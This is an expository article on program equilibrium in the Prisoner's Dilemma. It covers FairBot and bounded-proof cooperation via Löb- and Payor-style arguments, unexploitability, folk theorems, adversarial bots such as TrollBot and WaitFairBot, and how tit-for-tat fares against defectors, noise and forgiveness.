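Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states the general result that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The statement x can be "everyone in the group cooperates", so the lemma also covers groups of more than two. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this approach is roughly three times as efficient as earlier ones based on Löb's theorem, measured by proof length or complexity.

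Payor's rule is equivalent to FairBot's, but proving this requires Löb's theorem. So the short argument replaces the theorem only for programs whose code contains Payor's rule. The post *is there only one fairbot* notes that Slepnev's rule, which looks for a proof that both players take the same action, is also equivalent.

A program that uses Payor's rule also cannot be exploited if PA is sound. Suppose player 1 cooperates. Then PA has proved □A → B, so □A → B is true. Player 1's search ended after finitely many steps, so writing out the run gives a proof of A in PA. Therefore □A is true, and so is B, which means player 2 cooperates.

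### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists but does not give its length. FairBot(k) needs a proof of at most k symbols. Raising k allows longer proofs, but it also changes the sentence to prove, because k is part of the program's code.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation, and the result appeared in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a sentence that mentions k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem says:

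*If the proof system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then there is a threshold K such that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above K.*

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. Two copies of FairBot(k) therefore cooperate for every k above K. FairBot(k)'s safety from exploitation does not require a minimum k.

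The required proof fits within the limit once k is large enough, because a single proof of fixed length can cover all large values of k. Proving the sentence for one particular k takes a few more lines, which contain k as a number. In binary, even k = 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 digits, so the length of the required proof grows far more slowly than k.

A bounded version of Fact 3 is harder to obtain. If A has a proof of a certain length, we need to bound the length of a proof that such a proof exists. Critch's theorem requires that this length not grow too fast, and he thought it reasonable to expect linear growth in practical theorem provers. For their own proof system, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16.

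The weaker bound is enough because the argument uses it only for proofs that are very short compared with k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, which has 333 binary digits, the bound for a proof of 333 symbols is 333¹⁶, ignoring constants. That is about 10⁴⁰, far below k. If k is 10³⁰, which has 100 binary digits, the same calculation gives 10³², which exceeds k. This doesn't mean that cooperation fails at 10³⁰, since the degree-16 polynomial is only an upper bound.

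The two programs' proof-length limits don't have to be equal, but if one is much larger than the other, the smaller limit might be too short for a proof even to include the opponent's code. Critch therefore considers programs whose limits increase with the length of the opponent's code. For any two such programs that cooperate when they find a proof of the other's cooperation, there is a threshold such that they cooperate with each other if both limits are above it, even if the limits differ.

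### How large k has to be

Nobody has published a value of K for two copies of FairBot(k). Critch's proof and the version by Duclaux and colleagues show only that K exists. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, which gives a simple lower bound, but there is no explicit upper bound.

In September 2026 Levine listed an open problem about how many symbols a proof system might need to prove P if it can prove □P → P in k symbols. The problem is to find the smallest upper bound in terms of k and the length of P. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

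Levine also asks for an explicit K for FairBot(k) in a specific proof system. Finding one first requires filling in a step in Critch's proof, which uses the fact that certain functions of k eventually stay below others. The proof system itself has to be able to prove this fact. Duclaux and colleagues' proof of the bounded theorem covers everything needed for their system, but it doesn't give a value for K.

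A more modest project would be to run the search in a weak proof system for two specific programs and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Levine suggests repeating this for many pairs to see how fast this k grows with program length.

### The Lean formalisation

Duclaux and colleagues checked the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two copies of FairBot(k) in Lean. Critch and colleagues had assumed that their proof system met several efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues instead used a specific proof system and proved the properties they needed.

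Most of the work went into proving the bounded version of Fact 3. The first 23,000 lines of code define the proof system and the programs. They also prove that if this fact holds, the bounded theorem follows and FairBot(k) cooperates with itself. Proving the fact took another 96,000 lines, about 60% of the total. The whole formalisation contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took about two months.

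Duclaux and colleagues also studied matches between twelve programs. There are 78 possible pairs, counting each program's match with itself, and they determined the outcome of 69. For the other nine, they proved how the outcome depends on whether certain proofs fit within the length limit.

### When a program has to prove that a search fails

DBot, one of the twelve programs, runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and then does the opposite. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot(k). To prove that DBot cooperates, FairBot(k) has to prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails, and that it therefore defects against DefectBot.

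FairBot(k)'s match with DBot is one of its four undecided matches, because nobody knows whether such a proof fits within k symbols. If one does, both bots cooperate. Otherwise, FairBot(k) defects and gets 3, while DBot gets −1.

Duclaux and colleagues connect this to consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", where n is somewhat less than k. If the system could prove a contradiction within n symbols, a few more lines would turn that proof into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot(k)'s search would succeed. So a few extra lines also turn a proof that the search fails into a proof of Con(n). If the proof that the search fails fits within k symbols, the system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

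For every n, the system can prove Con(n), but nobody knows how long the shortest proof is. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that its length is at least n raised to some fixed positive power. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still open whether about n symbols are enough. If they are not, that would settle the match with DBot, because the proof FairBot(k) needs would be too long.

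The same question arises for PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot when its searches are unlimited and it uses PA+1 for the proof about DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that looks for both proofs in the same system, with at most k symbols each. Two copies of this version each get 2 if the proofs showing that searches fail fit within the limit, and 0 if they don't. The same holds when this version plays FairBot(k).

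Two copies of FairBot(k) avoid the problem because each only has to find a proof that the other cooperates, without having to prove that a search fails.

### The cost of a small k

If k is too small, FairBot(k) defects against programs that would cooperate with it. The table shows the payoffs when k is too small for FairBot(k) to find any proof and when k is large enough. FairBot(k)'s payoff is listed first. TitForTatBot runs its opponent's code against CooperateBot and copies the result.

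| Opponent | k too small | k large enough |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CooperateBot | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| FairBot(k) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

When k is small, FairBot(k) gains one extra point against CooperateBot, and CooperateBot loses three. A small k also makes both players lose two points when FairBot(k) plays TitForTatBot or another FairBot(k). TitForTatBot would have cooperated, but it copies FairBot(k)'s defection against CooperateBot.

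The value of k at which FairBot(k) starts to cooperate depends on the opponent. FairBot(k) may be able to prove that CooperateBot cooperates at a value of k too small for it to cooperate with a copy of itself.

A very large k isn't practical either, because the number of strings a simple search has to check grows exponentially with k. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 symbols.

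## What unexploitability guarantees in game theory, and what it does not

Game theorists judge a strategy by what it earns against different opponents and by whether a player would gain by replacing it. Much of how FairBot does on these two criteria follows from the fact that it never cooperates with a defector. From here on, we assume that k is large enough for FairBot(k) to find the proofs it needs.

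### Payoffs FairBot can count on

FairBot's matches end in (C,C), (D,D) or (D,C), with payoffs of 2 and 2, 0 and 0, or 3 and −1. This gives three bounds:

- FairBot earns at least P = 0 against every opponent.
- FairBot never earns less than its opponent. The payoffs are equal in the first two outcomes, and FairBot is four points ahead in the third.
- No opponent earns more than R = 2 against FairBot.

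In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome (C,D) breaks all three bounds, and no other outcome breaks any. So a program meets each bound exactly when it is unexploitable. DefectBot and CliqueBot also meet all three.

A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the ordinary game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by three. A cooperator may therefore get −1, while a defector never gets less than 0. Choosing at random can't guarantee more than 0, because a player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who cooperates with probability q gets 3q − p on average, which is −p if the opponent always defects. So the security level is 0.

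No program can guarantee more than 0, because the opponent may be DefectBot, against which every program gets 0 or −1. FairBot and DefectBot both guarantee at least 0, but two FairBots get 2 each, while two DefectBots get 0 each.

FairBot can lose a tournament even though it never scores less than its opponent in a match. DefectBot scores 3 points against each CooperateBot and FairBot scores only 2, so DefectBot will have the higher total if there are enough CooperateBots in the tournament.

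### Why two FairBots form an equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

Two FairBots playing each other get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, it still plays against the other player's FairBot, and no opponent of FairBot gets more than 2. So neither player can gain by switching, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. For example, a player who switches to DefectBot gets 0 instead of 2.

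The argument relies only on FairBot being unexploitable and cooperating with its own copy. Any program with both properties forms an equilibrium with its copy. CliqueBot has both, so two CliqueBots also form an equilibrium.

In the CliqueBot equilibrium, if a player changes anything in their program, even a comment, their payoff falls from 2 to at most 0. Game theorists call such an equilibrium *strict*. The FairBot equilibrium isn't strict, because a player can switch to CooperateBot and still get 2. FairBot cooperates with some programs that differ from it, which also makes its equilibrium less fragile than CliqueBot's.

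The equilibrium can fail when k is small. Suppose k is large enough for FairBot(k) to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, but too small for it to prove that its own copy does. Two copies then defect and get 0 each, and either player would gain two points by submitting CooperateBot instead.

Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since no program gets more than 0 against DefectBot. Making FairBot available therefore doesn't force anyone to cooperate. But a FairBot and a DefectBot are not in equilibrium, because the player who submitted DefectBot would get 2 instead of 0 by switching to FairBot.

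Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria of a game in which each player chooses one of eight programs, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. The second is a single equilibrium in which they cooperate with each other only some of the time and average 1.5 each. In the third, they always defect and get 0 each. In every equilibrium of the first group, each player submits FairBot(k) with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

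The 1/9 comes from an extreme case in which a player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and FairBot(k) with probability 1/9. DefectBot earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 against this mixture, because only CooperateBot cooperates with it. OBot, another of the eight programs, cooperates only with CooperateBot. TitForTatBot runs OBot against CooperateBot and copies OBot's move, so it cooperates with OBot, which earns 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/9 = 2. With any less FairBot in the mixture, DefectBot or OBot would earn more than 2, and the other player would switch to it.

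### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs programs can achieve in equilibrium, for games with any number of players. The answer depends on two conditions:

- A set of payoffs, one per player, is *feasible* if some combination of strategies produces it. The strategies may be random, but each player randomises independently.
- It is *individually rational* if every player gets at least its threat point. This is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can.

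His theorem says that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that meet both conditions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best response then gives 0, so the threat point equals the security level. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q, and any p and q for which neither payoff is negative can occur in equilibrium. This includes mutual cooperation, with p = q = 1, but also p = 1/3 and q = 1, where player 2 always cooperates and gets 0 while player 1 gets about 2.67.

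The proof generalises CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. The program compares the other players' programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays the agreed strategy. If one player's program differs, it plays the punishment that holds that player to its threat point. In the unequal example, player 2 gets 0 by keeping the program and at most 0 by changing it, so it has no reason to change. An equilibrium also cannot give a player less than 0, because that player would do better by submitting DefectBot.

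The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) summarises the older theorem: when patient players repeat a game, the equilibrium payoffs are all the averages of feasible payoffs that are individually rational. In those games, a player who deviates is punished in later rounds. Tennenholtz's programs can punish a deviation in a single round because they read the other program's code before they act.

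FairBot adds no new payoffs to this theorem, since two CliqueBots already get 2 each, but it removes the dependence on exact text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls the equilibria in the original proof extremely fragile because of that dependence.

Programs based on different ideas can also be in equilibrium with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines four programs: FairBot, CIMCIC, a version of PrudentBot, and ε-grounded Fair Bot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. With suitable settings, any two of the four cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

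The last of these programs shows that an equilibrium doesn't require unexploitability. If ε is 0.1, ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten. DefectBot then averages 0.3, more than it gets from FairBot but much less than the 2 each player gets from mutual cooperation. A player would gain by switching to DefectBot only if ε were above 2/3.

FairBot's approach is less general than Tennenholtz's. Oesterheld notes that none of these more robust approaches is enough to prove the folk theorem for games with any number of players.

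The theorem also doesn't account for how long programs take to run. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) proves a broader folk theorem for a model in which payoffs shrink as programs use more computing time. In such a model, FairBot(k)'s enormous search would reduce the payoff from mutual cooperation to less than 2.

### Exploitability in poker

In two-player zero-sum games such as poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. The *value* of the game to a player is the highest average payoff that player can guarantee. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent who responds to it as well as possible gains, on average, beyond the game's value to that opponent.

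In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value of the game is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The opponent gains 0.25 points per round, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

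Barasz and colleagues define unexploitability as a yes-or-no property, not a matter of degree. The poker definition can't be applied directly because the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't zero-sum. The best response to FairBot earns 2, two points above the security level, but FairBot also gets 2. If we counted the opponent's gain as exploitation, FairBot would seem more exploitable than DefectBot, whose opponents never get more than 0.

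A closer counterpart would measure how far a program's average payoff can fall below its security level. This maximum shortfall is 0 for FairBot and DefectBot, 1 for CooperateBot, and 0.1 for ε-grounded Fair Bot with ε = 0.1.

A strategy with an exploitability of 0 may not make the most of an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock. Similarly, FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, thought that rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play.

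### Opponents that deny FairBot the reward

FairBot is guaranteed only 0. A spiteful opponent can always defect and reduce FairBot's payoff from the 2 points of mutual cooperation to 0, though the opponent loses the same two points. Suppose the opponent counts every point FairBot gets as a loss of w points to itself. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 − 2w to it and mutual defection 0, so it prefers to defect only if w is above 1, meaning that it cares more about taking a point from FairBot than about getting one itself.

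For any program X, Barasz and colleagues describe an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 0 against this opponent, while DefectBot gets 3 (if X is DefectBot, another program that always defects gets 3). So no program can do best against every opponent. DupocTrollBot, which singles out FairBot(k), works in much the same way.

That opponent has to recognise X's text, which modal agents ignore. But a modal agent can still reward or punish a program for how it treats others. TrollBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, rewards programs that cooperate with DefectBot:

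```
TrollBot(X):
    if PA has a proof that X(DefectBot) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot, but it also gets −1 from DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against FairBot and both get 0.

The LessWrong post *Modal combat* uses TrollBot to show that no unexploitable program can win cooperation from every program that cooperates with somebody. TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. An unexploitable program defects against DefectBot, and PA is sound, so no such proof exists. TrollBot therefore defects against the unexploitable program, which has to defect too.

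TrollBot is one example of a general problem. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So neither can do at least as well as the other against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues left open whether some weaker but still useful standard of optimality exists. A commenter on *Modal combat* was more pessimistic and said the evidence pointed away from any deeply useful standard.

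### An opponent whose cooperation is too hard to prove

WaitFairBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, would cooperate with FairBot if it could prove that FairBot cooperates. But FairBot can't prove that WaitFairBot cooperates.

PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. For a chosen number n, WaitFairBot(n) cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold:

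1. PA+n proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot(n).
2. PA+n is consistent.

If PA is sound, the second condition is always true, so it never stops WaitFairBot(n) from cooperating with an opponent whose cooperation has been proved. But proving that WaitFairBot(n) cooperates requires proving that PA+n is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA+n can't prove this, and neither can PA, which is weaker. So FairBot finds no proof and defects. PA+n then has no proof that FairBot cooperates, so WaitFairBot(n) also defects, and both get 0. Two copies of WaitFairBot(n) defect against each other for the same reason.

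If FairBot uses the stronger proof system PA+(n+1), which has the consistency of PA+n as an axiom, an argument using Löb's theorem shows that it and WaitFairBot(n) cooperate. But this stronger FairBot does not reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(n+1). Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(n) once n is large enough. CooperateBot still reaches it because it cooperates without looking for a proof.

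### How much these opponents matter

DefectBot, TrollBot and WaitFairBot(n) can keep FairBot at 0, but they get 0 too, which is consistent with FairBot's guarantee. Barasz and colleagues claimed that FairBot never receives the sucker's payoff and that it cooperates with its own kind, not that it does best against everyone. An opponent can earn a positive payoff from FairBot only if both cooperate, so anyone who wants points has a reason to write a program whose cooperation FairBot can prove.

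FairBot can't be exploited, but that doesn't make it the best choice in every population. If every opponent is a DefectBot or a TrollBot, FairBot gets 0 from each. CooperateBot loses one point to each DefectBot and gains two from each TrollBot, so it does better than FairBot if there is more than one TrollBot for every two DefectBots. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a program like TrollBot to arise naturally. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, which is a judgement about likely opponents rather than a theorem.

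### Dividing the gains from cooperation

When two unexploitable deterministic programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither (C,D) nor (D,C) can occur. Both get 2 or both get 0, so they don't have to agree on how to divide the gains. Other games have several outcomes that are better for everyone than no agreement but favour different players.

Random choices create this problem even with the usual payoffs. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with probability 1/2 if it can prove that its opponent always cooperates, and otherwise defects. An opponent that provably always cooperates gets 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5, and player 1 gets 2.5. Both do better than the 0 they each get if both defect.

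FairBot rejects this offer because it can't prove that an opponent cooperates if that opponent does so only half the time. Both then get 0. A program required only to average at least its security level could accept, because 0.5 is more than 0, or it could hold out for more. If both players submit programs that demand the 2.5 share, both programs defect and get 0. Both are safe, in that they never average less than 0, but each misses the 2 points it would have received on equal terms.

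Games with more actions than the prisoner's dilemma require a more general kind of program. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) defines modal agents for any number of players and actions. Each agent has one logical formula per action, and exactly one of these formulas must be true. This specifies how an agent chooses an action, but not which of several agreements it should seek. Barasz and colleagues say that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, but they do not show how to resolve it.

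They also describe a harder case, in which three programs must divide a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on a split. Suppose the prize is 3 points and the programs consider taking 1 each. Two could instead take 1.5 each and leave the third with nothing. The third could then offer one of them 2 points and keep 1. Whatever the split, some pair can do better by changing it, even if all three programs can read one another and prove everything about one another.

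## Tit-for-tat against a defector in repeated play

FairBot has to read its opponent's source code. Players who can't read each other's code can still cooperate conditionally if they meet more than once, because each can treat the other's earlier moves as evidence. In the repeated (or iterated) Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play round after round, see each other's move at the end of each round, and add up their payoffs. The best-known conditional cooperator for this game is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. (TitForTatBot, from the matches described earlier, runs its opponent's code instead of remembering earlier rounds.)

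Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Each program played a repeated game against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the program with the highest average payoff won. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have given Axelrod a different winner.

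These scores are averages over a field of programs that cooperated in about 75% of their moves, so we can learn little from them about how tit-for-tat does against a defector.

### One match against a constant defector

Against a player who always defects, the match goes like this, with tit-for-tat's payoff first:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | D | D |
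| Defector | D | D | D | D |
| Payoffs | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round, while the defector gains 3. Both score 0 in every later round. FairBot would score 0 from the first round.

Over 100 rounds, the loss averages a hundredth of a point per round. But tit-for-tat loses that point again to each new defector, because it has no earlier moves to copy. It loses 100 points to a hundred different defectors, or to a single defector who can return under a hundred different names. In a one-round match, tit-for-tat does the same as CooperateBot.

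### Why the deficit never exceeds four points

A cleverer opponent might defect, make peace and then defect again. This doesn't help it to pull further ahead.

The two players' payoffs differ only in the outcomes (C,D) and (D,C). The opponent scores four points more than tit-for-tat in (C,D) and four points fewer in (D,C). Since tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move, (C,D) occurs exactly when the opponent switches from cooperating to defecting, and (D,C) occurs exactly when the opponent switches back. Tit-for-tat starts as if the opponent had cooperated before round 1, so a defection in round 1 also counts as a switch. The opponent must switch back to cooperating before it can switch to defecting again, so (C,D) occurs at most once more than (D,C).

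Let dₜ be 1 if the opponent defects in round t and 0 if it cooperates, with d₀ = 0. The opponent gains 4(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) points on tit-for-tat in round t. Summed over n rounds, all but the last term cancel, so the opponent's lead is 4dₙ, which is four points if it defected in round n and zero if it cooperated. With other payoffs, the lead is at most T − S.

This holds however long the game lasts, even if the opponent knows it is facing tit-for-tat. It also means that tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match. The strategy won Axelrod's tournaments because both it and its opponents scored well.

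With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat's total over the whole match never falls below −1, compared with FairBot's minimum of 0, so a small deficit against the opponent can't mean that both players did badly. Tit-for-tat cooperates on its first move, which lowers its total by 1 point. Each later cooperation also lowers its total by 1 point, but only follows a round in which the opponent cooperated and tit-for-tat gained 3.

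### Other games with the same bound

In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) ask which other games have this property. They call a strategy *essentially unbeatable* if no opponent can ever lead it in total payoff by more than the largest difference between the players' payoffs in a single round. They consider symmetric two-player games and let tit-for-tat start with any action, since not every game has a cooperative one.

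When each player has only two actions, tit-for-tat is always essentially unbeatable, by the same argument about switching back and forth. In chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the paper's version, an opponent who goes straight while tit-for-tat swerves gains three points. To do it again, the opponent first has to swerve while tit-for-tat goes straight, which gives the three points back.

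With three actions, the argument can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can cycle through paper, scissors and rock. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous action, and each action in the cycle beats the one before it, so the opponent wins every round from the second on.

Duersch and colleagues prove that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable exactly in *exact potential games*. A symmetric two-player game is an exact potential game when we can give every action x a number f(x) so that a player who chooses x against y gets f(x) − f(y) more than the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, f(D) = 4 and f(C) = 0. Tit-for-tat plays the opponent's previous action, so the opponent's lead is again a sum whose middle terms cancel, leaving f of the opponent's last action minus f of tit-for-tat's first.

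The other half of the proof concerns an opponent who cycles through three actions. If tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable, a full cycle can't give the opponent a lead, because repeating the cycle would increase that lead without limit. Reversing the cycle reverses the sign of the lead, so the lead must be zero in both directions. If the lead is zero for every cycle of three actions, the game has the form described above.

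Many standard economic models meet the condition, including public goods games and competition between two firms that choose quantities under linear demand. So the bound applies beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it depends on how payoffs compare across actions.

In exact potential games, the same bound also holds for every strategy that copies the opponent's last action whenever the opponent has just earned more. Examples include constant defection and the *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, does not meet this condition. It never defects against an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating, so that opponent gains four points every two rounds, without limit.

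### When defecting doesn't pay

The opponent's incentive to defect depends on how much the future matters, so we can't infer it from a bounded deficit alone. The *discount factor* δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can also represent the chance that there is a next round.

All that matters to tit-for-tat's opponent about the past is what tit-for-tat will do next, and this is simply the opponent's own last move. An opponent with a best plan can therefore always respond in the same way when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and in the same way when it is about to defect. This leaves only three plans to compare:

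- Always cooperating pays R in every round, with a discounted total of R/(1 − δ).
- Always defecting pays T once and then P, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, starting with a defection, pays T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as good as alternating if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Exploiting tit-for-tat therefore gains a player nothing if δ is at least the larger of these two fractions, both of which are 1/3 with the payoffs used here.

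| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.92 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 11.05 |

If δ is the chance of another round, a game with δ = 1/3 lasts only one and a half rounds on average, so the game doesn't have to be long. Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 require a higher δ, because they make the two fractions 1/2 and 2/3. When δ is between those values, an opponent can gain by alternating but not by always defecting. In his second tournament, however, the announced chance of the game ending after each move was only 0.00346, so δ was above 0.99.

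When δ is at least 1/3, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. So are two constant defectors, at any δ.

The condition on δ concerns the opponent's incentives. A spiteful or badly written opponent may defect anyway, and tit-for-tat then loses a point of payoff even if δ is 0.9. FairBot's safety doesn't depend on the opponent's incentives.

### A known last round

Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, and there is no discounting. An opponent who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 20 points. One who cooperates nine times and defects in the last round gets 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Tit-for-tat then gets 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, since it has no eleventh round in which to respond. Defecting in the last two rounds would give the opponent only 19.

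If both players reason this way, each expects the other to defect in round 10 whatever happens earlier, so cooperating in round 9 can't earn a reward in round 10. Both then defect in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players know the number of rounds.

Axelrod's first tournament had matches of a fixed length. For the second, he drew five match lengths at random beforehand and didn't tell the entrants what they were, so no program could plan to defect in the final round.

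The only round of a one-shot game is also its last. Two FairBots still cooperate in it because they respond to each other's code instead of earlier moves.

### A single mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Real players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, and player 2 defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
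| Player 1 | C | C | D | C | D |
| Player 2 | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| Payoffs | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 |

Player 1 copies the mistaken defection in round 3, while player 2 copies player 1's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Each averages (T + S)/2 = 1 point per round instead of 2. The next mistake may restore cooperation, but it may just as well lead to mutual defection, which gives each player 0.

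If each move goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, we can work out the payoffs exactly. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3, so when both players are equally likely to cooperate, each expects twice that probability in points. Every round of copying brings the probability closer to 1/2, and the expected payoff in round n is

1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1%, this falls from 1.98 in round 1 to 1.36 in round 50 and 1.02 in round 200. A smaller ε only delays the decline. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

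Mistakes also let tit-for-tat's deficit exceed four points. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat should defect from round 2 on. If it accidentally cooperates once every hundred rounds, it loses another point each time and the defector gains another three, so the deficit grows as long as the match lasts.

### The price of forgiveness

*Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after the opponent cooperates, as tit-for-tat does, but it also forgives a defection with probability q by cooperating in the next round. When two such players start taking turns to defect, one of them has a chance to forgive in each round, so the alternation lasts 1/q rounds on average before cooperation resumes. With q = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, their long-run average payoff is about 1.94, compared with 1 for two ordinary tit-for-tat players.

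If q is too high, an opponent does better by defecting. A constant defector gets T with probability q and P otherwise, which averages 3q here. An alternating opponent gets T when it defects, and when it cooperates it gets R with probability q and S otherwise. If the players don't discount the future, neither plan beats steady cooperation as long as q is no larger than

min{ (R − P)/(T − P), 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) }.

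The first term comes from the constant defector and the second from the alternating one. Both are 2/3 with the payoffs used here. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/2 and 1/3, so the limit is 1/3.

Molander concludes that a player can add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation. This is right if exploitation means that the opponent earns more than it would by cooperating. But generous tit-for-tat still keeps losing points to a constant defector. With q = 1/3, it loses 1 point in the first round and an average of 1/3 in each later one. After 100 rounds it has an average of −34 points and the defector has 102, a deficit of 136 compared with 4 for tit-for-tat. The defector would have earned 200 by cooperating, so defecting was still a bad choice.

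Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but has rules for getting out of alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 moves, it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly defects. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error per move, the program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because many entrants would have prepared for errors if the rules had included them.

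Tit-for-tat's lead also depends on which other strategies are competing. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, in play without errors, strategies trained by learning algorithms took most of the top places. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result of any original entry. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that does well in every kind of environment.

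### Strategies that control the relation between payoffs

Tit-for-tat is a *zero-determinant strategy*, a type that Press and Dyson (2012) made famous in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. A player who uses such a strategy can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. The name comes from a determinant in the calculation that becomes zero.

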